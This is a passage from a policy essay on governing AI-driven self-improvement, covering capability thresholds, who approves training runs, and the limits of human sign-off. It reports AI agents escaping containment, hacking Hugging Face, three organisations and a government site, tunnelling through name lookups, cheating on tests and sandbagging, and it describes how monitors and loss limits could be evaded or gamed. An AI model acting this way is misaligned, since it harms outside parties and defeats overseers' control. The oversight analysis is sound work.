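A threshold based on task length would avoid the problem of measuring a company's speed. METR gives models software tasks, rates each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. The critique of OpenAI's red line proposes that developers halt when the horizon passes two months, which is about how long a good researcher working without AI needs to write a paper that NeurIPS would accept. The critique concedes that the exact number is arbitrary, but the developer would commit to it in advance, and an independent body would measure the horizon.

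The proposal is a leading indicator, so testers could measure Alder before it did any work on Birch. It is also possible to estimate when the halt would come. According to Anthropic, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours in the spring of 2026. The time until the horizon reaches a limit is

months left = doubling time × log₂(limit / current horizon)

Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours, roughly 21 times the current 16 hours. That takes 4.4 doublings, so at one doubling every three and a half months, the halt would come after about 15 months, in the summer of 2027. If two months means calendar time, the limit is about 1,460 hours and the halt would come after about 23 months, in March 2028, the month by which OpenAI wants to have its automated researcher. The critique's estimate of roughly two years matches the calendar reading. Working hours make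 more sense, because METR counts the time experts spend on a task. A law would have to specify which hours count, or the developer could use the calendar reading to continue for eight more months.

The trend seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if there is a systematic error in the human times. At the current rate of doubling, such an error would move the halt about four months earlier or later. METR's original analysis ignored people's failed attempts, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would make the halt one to two months earlier.

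The bigger difficulty is that METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, models would take about a year to go from the bottom of that interval to the top. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of those it has only guessed how long a person would need. Mythos Preview was already near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

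To enforce a two-month limit, testers would need tasks that take people two months or more. Timing one expert on each of 30 such tasks would take at least 60 months of skilled work, and a single attempt per task would give only a rough average. Models might be able to do the tasks by the time the testers finished. A lower limit, such as two weeks, would require less expert time to measure. But if the trend since the spring has held, the best models of December 2026 have a horizon of nearly 80 working hours, so a two-week limit would apply almost at once.

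Task length is also an uncertain guide to how much a model can contribute to research. Much research lacks the clear goals and tests that software tasks have, so a model could pass the limit on programming tasks and still be unable to write a good paper. Another model could stay below the limit and still greatly speed up research by completing thousands of one-day tasks for the people who make the decisions.

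### Perplexity as a shared limit

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different quantity in November 2026. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss on a text of *N* tokens is

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(correct token)

and its perplexity is e^loss. Suppose a text has three tokens and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 ≈ 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of zero, so lower is better. Developers measure the loss after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

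Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other methods in AI draw on the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a very large body of text, so tracking progress in prediction means tracking what drives the rest. OpenAI has done this internally since at least 2019 and published its results along with the proposal. On company code it had kept out of training, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

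Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until they understand their models' behaviour well enough and have better ways to monitor it, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. If the limit were a loss of 0.70, for example, Birch's developer would have to stop pretraining when Birch reached it and could resume only after achieving the agreed monitoring milestone. Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Altman and Brockman supported the idea a week later and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but did not name a level either, according to Constantin.

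A limit on pretraining loss applies to a successor whether people or an earlier model developed it, so regulators don't have to decide who designed what. It also accounts for better training methods, because a more efficient method lowers the loss even if the developer uses no extra chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers a loss limit to a compute limit for this reason. The developer can also check the loss during pretraining, long before anyone can use the model.

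In a reply on 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out much of what makes models capable. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining. That 15.5-point gap is more than six months of progress at the index's recent rate of about 29 points a year, which dprkay gives for Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz points out that on OpenAI's own graph, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore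 have allowed all of that progress.

Kaplan also considers loss easy to game. One problem is that the number depends on how a developer measures it. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 800 on the same page, but one splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 500 longer ones. The first model's average loss per token is 0.8 and the second's is 1.6, even though they predict the page equally well. A developer close to the limit could therefore raise its reported loss by switching to longer tokens. Dividing by the number of characters instead would prevent this trick but not others. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so a developer could raise its loss by adding unusual code to the test. For the same reason, a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI need not mean the same thing as a loss of 0.76 at Anthropic.

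Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone gives developers an incentive to put more compute into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". A model rewarded for high scores can learn to cheat on its tests. Birch's developer could stop pretraining at a loss of 0.70 and then spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning as planned. Birch would comply with the limit but might be more capable and harder to trust than a model that had continued pretraining.

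Comparability is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. Mowshowitz argues that the numbers need not be comparable across companies at first, because how they change from one model to the next within a company is already informative. Companies could also agree on a shared secret test. The gap between loss and capability is more serious. But Pachocki asked for other measurements as well, and Kaplan's argument is strongest against a limit that uses loss alone. A second limit on benchmark scores after reinforcement learning would have separated o1 from GPT-4o, but it would also bring back the problems with benchmarks, including the shortage of hard tasks.

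### Why a compute line misses strong models

Training compute is the easiest of these quantities to count. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a developer can calculate the total before training starts. Lawmakers have often used a threshold of 10^26 operations, which is enough to train a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

A threshold of 10^26 training operations would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Kaplan disclosed that the company trained most of them, including some that advanced the frontier, with less compute than that, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Regulators who relied on those estimates would have thought the threshold covered models that fell below it.

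A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated mainly because methods improve. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better methods. Epoch AI estimates that the pretraining compute needed for a given result halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take between about 2.5 × 10^24 and 3.1 × 10^25 in two years. Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but they would have to guess how fast methods were improving, and a lower threshold would also affect many weaker models and smaller developers.

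A fixed compute threshold works especially badly as a limit on AI-led research, because AI is good at saving compute. In the running example, an agent rewrites Birch's training code so that it needs a fifth less computation. If the original plan called for 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the new one needs 9.6 × 10^25. The rewrite helps Alder build its successor, but it also brings the training run below the threshold for review.

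Compute is still useful for other kinds of limit. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and agents need chips both to think and to run their experiments. A cap on all the compute a developer uses for research would cover thousands of small experiments as well as the main run, and the developer could not avoid it by splitting one large run into several. But if methods become twice as efficient each year, a fixed cap allows the equivalent of twice as much research each year, so regulators would have to tighten it to keep the pace constant.

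## Who should approve AI-led training

Once a threshold applies, someone has to decide whether training may go ahead. Suppose Alder has prepared Birch's main run, and the rule requires approval before it starts. Six kinds of approver could give it, and they differ in what they know, how fast they can act and what they gain from approving.

| Approver | What it would see | What it could stop | Speed | Interest in saying yes | Answers to |
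|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | Nearly everything, including raw logs | Its own runs | Minutes | Strong: the run is its own work | Its managers |
| Company safety committee | Test results and staff reports | Only what company leaders let it stop | Hours to days | Moderate: its members work for the company | Company leaders |
| Chief executive or board | Mostly summaries | Any run in the company | Hours to days | Strong: revenue and rivals | The board; the board's electors |
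| Outside evaluator | What its agreement with the company allows | Nothing, unless a contract or law gives it a veto | Weeks to months | Some: it wants to keep its access | Its funders and readers |
| National regulator | What the law lets it demand | Any run in its territory, if the law says so | Usually months | Little commercial interest, but perhaps a national one | Legislature and courts |
| International body | What member states let it inspect | Nothing without its members' help | Months or longer | Little | Member states |

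The approvers at the top of the table know the most about Birch and generally have the most to gain from it. A researcher can read the agents' logs the same evening, but may have spent a year preparing the run. An international inspector would have no stake in Birch, but would probably be the last to hear of it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people in the first three rows currently make the decision.

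### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When staff begin using a model for real work, the model gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. Before allowing it, OpenAI tests whether the model gets round restrictions and how easy its behaviour is to monitor.

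The review before staff use would matter a lot for Alder, because once in staff use Alder would get access to the code and systems that produce Birch. But a model can do a great deal before that review. OpenAI mentions a research set-up in which 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. A team of that size could design much of Birch without leaving the research stage.

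Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The journalist Peters reported in *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases* that in 2024 OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. In November 2026 the company described the committee as overseeing decisions at all three stages. Oversight of training is useful only if it includes a similar power to delay, because Birch could finish training and start work on Cedar before there was a release to delay.

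Accounts also differ on who at OpenAI does the underlying assessments. The Financial Times reported in August that in July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI has also begun to move approval into training itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability. A developer could therefore have the required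 documentation for Birch and still lack a convincing argument that training it is safe.

Approval is more useful if someone can withdraw it. OpenAI's Control Room, a central system for research workloads, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. According to 日本時事新聞, it acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not rely on each researcher to write a stop function. The delay comes from stored copies of earlier permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. If the Control Room fails, frontier models in research also stop producing output.

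### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI has used its power to stop research, even though this delayed its own work. In July, during a cybersecurity test, its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each one to decide whether it could resume.

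OpenAI announced a second pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. One reason was the early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never paused parts of its development over safety before, and that its own policy had committed it to do so at that threshold. But OpenAI said some Astra training and evaluation continued in environments that met the new security requirements, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused until the company had moved them there.

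OpenAI also changed who can stop a run. If its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity without waiting for a committee to meet. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

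The new arrangements failed within five weeks. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the system that translates website names into addresses and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The Control Room's 35 seconds begin with the order to stop, so a faster switch does not shorten the wait for someone to give that order.

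OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers to the network. It decided to start a fresh run rather than resume training the model involved.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's August pause. It argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Each company may have been right about its own models, but no outside body with the power to decide had compared them. TechSpot noted that by late September Anthropic had admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

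### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's current scaling policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy. The company's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and collect criticism from colleagues. These two officers then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or deployment that depends on it may proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report and the decision afterwards.

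Both bodies have to approve the report only if "marginal risk analysis" played a major role in a decision to proceed. This is the argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks. It makes sense to require more approval for this argument, since any company in a race could use it. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgement calls about what the policy means, so one of the two people who want to proceed can influence whether they need anyone else's consent.

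Anthropic's most unusual safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described in 2023 as five trustees with no financial interest in the company who would elect a majority of the board within four years. Under the scaling policy, the trustees can demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and the company needs their consent to its choice of reviewers. The board must consult them before changing the policy. But they have no vote on an ordinary training run. To stop one against the chief executive's wishes, they would have to work through the directors they elect, which could easily take longer than the run.

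Outside review usually comes too late to affect the first decision. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a model crosses its threshold for automated research and the public Risk Report omits so much that readers can't judge it. The reviewers get the private report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly, but they cannot block anything. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report. If it determines that a model used only by staff poses significantly greater risks than those it has already covered, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Alder could therefore work on Birch for a month before outsiders learned of the danger.

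The duty to obtain a review applies to particular models. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold, but it based this partly on future models, so the duty may not apply. METR had nevertheless already carried out a review by agreement.

### The case for company approval

The best reason to leave the decision with the company is that it knows more than outsiders do. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, yet found that much of the secret evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a regulator with less access would know even less. Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain, but they could run another experiment the next day.

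Government approval would also be slower. In September a person at OpenAI acknowledged the alert within 18 minutes, and no government agency reviews technical evidence that quickly. Each additional approver adds a risk that training methods will leak. If a less careful developer obtained those methods, outside review would have made the world more dangerous.

These arguments are much stronger for stopping a run than for starting one. An agent that has reached the internet may do damage within minutes, so the nearest engineer should be able to stop it. A main training run takes months to prepare and can usually wait a few weeks for a second opinion. The approver also doesn't have to be the person who knows the most. Judges can decide cases about events they did not witness because both sides have to show them evidence. Secrecy is a harder problem, but reviewers can work inside the company's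 buildings on its machines, as OpenAI's outside assessors now do.

### The case for outside approval

The people who approve training at a company usually gain from it. The online critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points to a clause in the *Preparedness Framework* that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without similar safeguards. OpenAI must first acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and conclude that overall risk does not meaningfully increase. But OpenAI assesses that risk itself, when competition gives it the most reason to want to lower its safeguards.

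Such an interest can also affect how a company describes a measurement. In its public risk report, Anthropic put its speedup below twofold, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, according to Brinsa. The wording would have mattered less if an outside approver had seen the private figure.

Employees can object, but they depend on the company for their jobs. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their dismissal from OpenAI's safety staff left former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had helped lead the programme on safety cases. All three deny breaking the company's rules, but theirs is only one side of the dispute. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, researchers are a weak check on a training run if they wonder whether a safety objection could end their careers.

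Outsiders also bear risks they never agreed to. Hugging Face had no say in the test that led to the break-in. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, and the authorities heard of it only in September, according to TechSpot. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed individual patients' records. A company can underestimate such harms even when it weighs them honestly, because it benefits from faster research while other people bear part of the harm.

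### What outside evaluators can do now

OpenAI's system card, or published safety report, for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for several dangers but none for self-improvement. It was the only danger under the framework that OpenAI assessed without them, which is odd because it is the one most closely tied to the company's own research plans. According to the online critique, the testing organisation SecureBio and an American government centre examined biological risks. Another outside firm and the American and British governments' testers examined cyberattacks, and Apollo Research tested for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

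On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a broader arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. This should make a hidden fault in Alder easier to find, but it does not fill the gap in the GPT-5.5 card, because testing whether Alder behaves well does not show whether it can build Birch.

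The access is also narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some restrictions are reasonable in a first trial, but evaluators who can talk only to people the company has chosen are unlikely to hear about problems they didn't know to ask about.

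### Regulators and international bodies

A regulator could have the power to refuse approval, which evaluators lack, but existing law gives it little opportunity to use such a power before training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European Union law, applies mainly to models the company has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Birch could spend months in training without coming under these procedures. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before deployment, which would still leave the decision to start training to developers.

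One objection is that regulators lack expertise. This is true of most agencies, but government testers already examine frontier models for biological and cyber risks, so the skills can exist in the public sector. Keeping skilled staff there is difficult when companies pay far more, and an agency that falls behind may come to rely on the companies it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation found serious faults in the arrangement.

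An industry can gain influence over its regulator, which is known as capture, without bribing anyone. Officials may hope for jobs at the companies, or hear the companies' arguments every day and nobody else's. A powerful agency can be dangerous even if the industry has no influence over it. A government that can veto Birch could favour a loyal developer or demand military access in return for approval. Lawmakers could limit the agency to refusing or delaying runs on published safety grounds, require written reasons and let companies appeal to a court. These limits would make abuse harder but would also slow decisions.

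An international body would have less reason to favour one country's developers, and is the only approver on the list that could apply one standard to American and Chinese companies. In *Our principles*, OpenAI anticipates periods when it must work with governments and international agencies to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". But no international body can currently refuse a training run. The closest model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects nuclear sites and can report violations to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. The United States and China both have that veto, so a similar body would be weakest against the two countries with the strongest developers.

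### The limits that Altman and Brockman propose

In their essay of 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, place the decision between the company and an outside authority. Developers would agree on shared limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and each would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing a limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, with perplexity as one measure of progress. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than do so in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future".

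As Constantin points out, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The lack of enforcement is a more serious problem than the lack of a number, which developers could negotiate once they had agreed on a measure. In the essay, OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that cautious labs need shared rules so that they are not left behind. A developer that secretly ignored a shared limit would gain the same advantage over those that kept to it.

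Agreements among rivals are also legally risky, because competition law restricts deals to limit production. According to TechSpot, Altman's support for Anthropic's call to slow development has helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A limit set by a public authority would be easier to defend in court.

Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. In 2023, they and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that the public should democratically determine the limits of such systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. The 2023 essay was more specific about enforcement and suggested an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect developers and require audits.

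### Approval with two keys

A two-key design requires both the company and an outside body to consent to a training run. Nuclear missile crews follow a similar rule, in which two officers have to act together to launch. The company contributes its knowledge, and the outside body has no stake in the product. The design also limits the state's power, because a regulator could not force a company to train a model that its staff consider unsafe.

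Anthropic's policy already requires two people to decide, but both work for the company. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate. A two-key law would give those third parties a vote on Birch's main run and on Alder's move from isolated research to staff use. The company could still approve small experiments alone, so the outside body would not be overwhelmed with requests.

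The benefit of requiring two approvals depends on how independent the two judgements are. Suppose the company and the outside body would each wrongly pass 20% of unsafe runs. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will pass only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the outside body sees only the evidence that the company selects, it will tend to miss the same problems, and the share could stay close to 20%. Requiring two approvals also blocks more safe runs. If each approver independently refuses 10% of safe runs, at least one of them will refuse 19% (1 − 0.9²).

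A company that can pick and pay its own outside evaluator has reason to pick a lenient one. Anthropic's rules help by barring evaluators with a financial interest in the company and requiring the Trust's consent to the choice. A regulator could go further by assigning evaluators to companies and paying the evaluators from a levy on all developers.

If the company wants to train Birch and the outside body refuses, the run should wait while the company fixes the problem or appeals. The outside body needs a deadline, perhaps 30 days, or it could block a run without ever giving a reason. If it misses the deadline, it would be safer to keep the run on hold and let the company ask a court or an appeal panel to order a decision. If silence counted as approval, a company could start its run by sending more documents than anyone can read in a month. A month's delay is expensive for the company, but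 the harm to the public from a dangerous successor would be harder to undo.

Disagreements about facts need a different rule. For example, Anthropic judged that its July models were below its threshold for automated research, while METR thought they might have crossed it. A law could treat a threshold as crossed once either side concludes it has been. The extra safeguards would then apply without anyone having to settle whether research had sped up by a factor of 1.97 or 2. This rule would sometimes trigger safeguards unnecessarily, so it suits thresholds that lead to closer review better than those that force a long halt.

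Either the developer or an outside body should be able to stop a training run alone, but both should have to agree before it restarts. In September, OpenAI decided by itself to stop its most capable models and, eleven days later, to resume. Under this rule, it could have stopped them just as quickly, but the outside body would have had to inspect the repaired network before training started again.

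## Whether human sign-off works as a check

Someone who signs off on a training run can stop a bad one only if they can tell that it is bad, which takes time and evidence. As AI systems produce more, the reviewer has less time for each decision, and how much less depends on which decisions need sign-off.

### Four places to require approval

Alder's developer could require approval for every change to Birch's code or data, for every experiment, for each large training run, or only for each new generation, before staff start using Birch in Alder's place. Suppose the developer has 50 reviewers who each spend 1,600 hours a year on this, 80,000 hours in total. With invented but plausible numbers of decisions, the time works out like this:

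| Approval for | Decisions a year | Time for each | What the reviewer has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 200,000 | 24 minutes | The exact lines that changed, but little about their effect on Birch |
| Every experiment | 20,000 | 4 hours | The question, method and cost, but no results |
| Each large training run | 20 | 4,000 hours | The full design and the results of smaller experiments |
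| Each new generation | 4 | 20,000 hours | The finished model, which testers can examine |

Someone who reviews each change separately might spot a line that alters how Alder grades its successor, Birch, but could hardly tell what effect thousands of such lines have together. If the review instead covers the whole generation, the reviewer can test Birch directly but will probably never see that line, and by then the developer has already paid for the training.

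Now suppose research runs 30 times faster, the example Hastings-Woodhouse uses to argue for a hard limit on speed. The developer makes 6 million changes a year. Reading them as thoroughly as before takes 2.4 million hours, or 1,500 reviewers. If the staff only triples, to 150, then

share unread = 1 − (growth in review hours / growth in changes) = 1 − 3/30 = 90%

The reviewers would leave 5.4 million changes unread and would need nine more years to read them. They could instead open every change, but they would have less than two and a half minutes for each. If better software made each reviewer twice as fast with no loss of care, 80% of the changes would still go unread. The developer could also make research wait for thorough review, but research would then run three times faster instead of thirty.

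Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, although METR estimates that the company's progress has sped up only about twofold. An engineer who spent five hours a week reviewing colleagues' work in 2024 would now need 40 hours to do it as carefully. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites similar figures from the analytics company GitClear. Daily users of AI produced about four times as much code as non-users, but were only about 12% more productive than they themselves had been a year earlier. The fourfold and 12% figures have different baselines, but reviewers have to check all the extra code.

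When people can't read every change, automated tests still run on all of them, and reviewers can read a random sample. If 1% of changes share a fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). Sampling is a good way to find a fault that recurs throughout Alder's work, as long as reviewers recognise it, but it will almost certainly miss a single disastrous change among six million.

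This problem mostly doesn't affect large training runs, because the supply of chips limits how many a developer can do. With twenty runs a year, reviewers would still have 4,000 hours for each, although each run would now depend on the results of many more experiments.

### Code review at Anthropic

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that code review had become a bottleneck, and that customers reported many changes were skimmed rather than read closely. At Anthropic, the share of proposed changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company assigned a team of Claude agents to review nearly every change. The agents look for bugs, try to rule out false alarms and rank what remains by severity, but a person still has to approve the change.

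A reviewer may read a good change closely and have no comments, so the 16% does not mean people ignored the other 84%. Still, engineers marked less than 1% of the agents' findings as incorrect, which suggests human reviewers had been missing a lot. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. At $20 per review, Alder's developer would pay $4 million a year to review 200,000 changes and $120 million to review 6 million.

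Anthropic tested automated review on bugs that had got past the checks in use at the time and caused failures on its chatbot website. The review would have caught about a third of them. If the number of changes grew by half and bugs stayed equally common, the remaining two-thirds would cause about as many incidents as before (1.5 × 2/3 = 1).

The test covers only bugs that eventually broke something. If Alder's grading program rewards the wrong answers, Birch trains without crashing but learns the wrong thing. The figure of a third therefore can't be applied to faults in training, which an automated reviewer may find harder to recognise.

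Reviewers have limited attention for other work too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that in August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organisation. A researcher there who did nothing but watch agents could spend about three minutes on each hour of the agents' work.

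Agents spend a lot of time idle when they have to wait for human sign-off. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business (*Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, 2026). If a rule is meant to keep people in control of training, some idle time is acceptable.

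Companies under commercial pressure may not keep human sign-off for every change. Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, reports that the median wait for a first review at the software company Assembled rose from 3.5 hours to over 16 after engineers adopted coding agents. In response, the company built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes without human approval.

### How people treat a machine's recommendations

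Even a reviewer with enough time may defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and two colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed about 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed about 97% of those events.

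Expertise only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, all groups rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. The radiologists could see the whole image and could have ignored the suggestion. A person approving Birch's training would have less to go on, since no one yet knows the right answer. Writing down their own judgement before seeing Alder's recommendation would probably help approvers.

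The largest body of evidence on approving AI agents' actions comes from Claude Code, which used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of the requests. Most commands are harmless, so careful users would also accept most of them, and Anthropic needed an experiment to find out whether people were reading the requests.

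A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more requests.

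Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check its default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be with their own files. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since people who click quickly get through more requests. But the true figure would have to be much higher than 13.6% for human sign-off to be an adequate safeguard.

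These results apply best to approving single changes and small experiments, which also come in large numbers. They apply much less to a committee that considers a few large training runs a year and will take the blame if one goes wrong. Claude Code users reject bigger requests more often, turning down 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A user may reject a safe plan because another approach looks better, so the 39% suggests that users are paying attention but doesn't show that they can spot danger.

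Approving a plan has its own weakness, because the approver has to trust the agent to follow it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that every commercially used remedy for approval fatigue either requires the user to trust more or relies on a separate barrier, such as a sandbox that isolates the agent. So if the developer's committee approves a plan for Birch, someone will have to compare the actual run with the plan.

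Whether sign-off works also depends on what the request contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was too uninformative to judge. For example, approving a short command that runs a script also approves whatever code the script contains. These are reports of failures, so they can't show how often approval fails. A training run can also start with one short command that names a settings file. An approver who sees only that command learns nothing about Birch's data, graders or size.

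### What makes an approval informative

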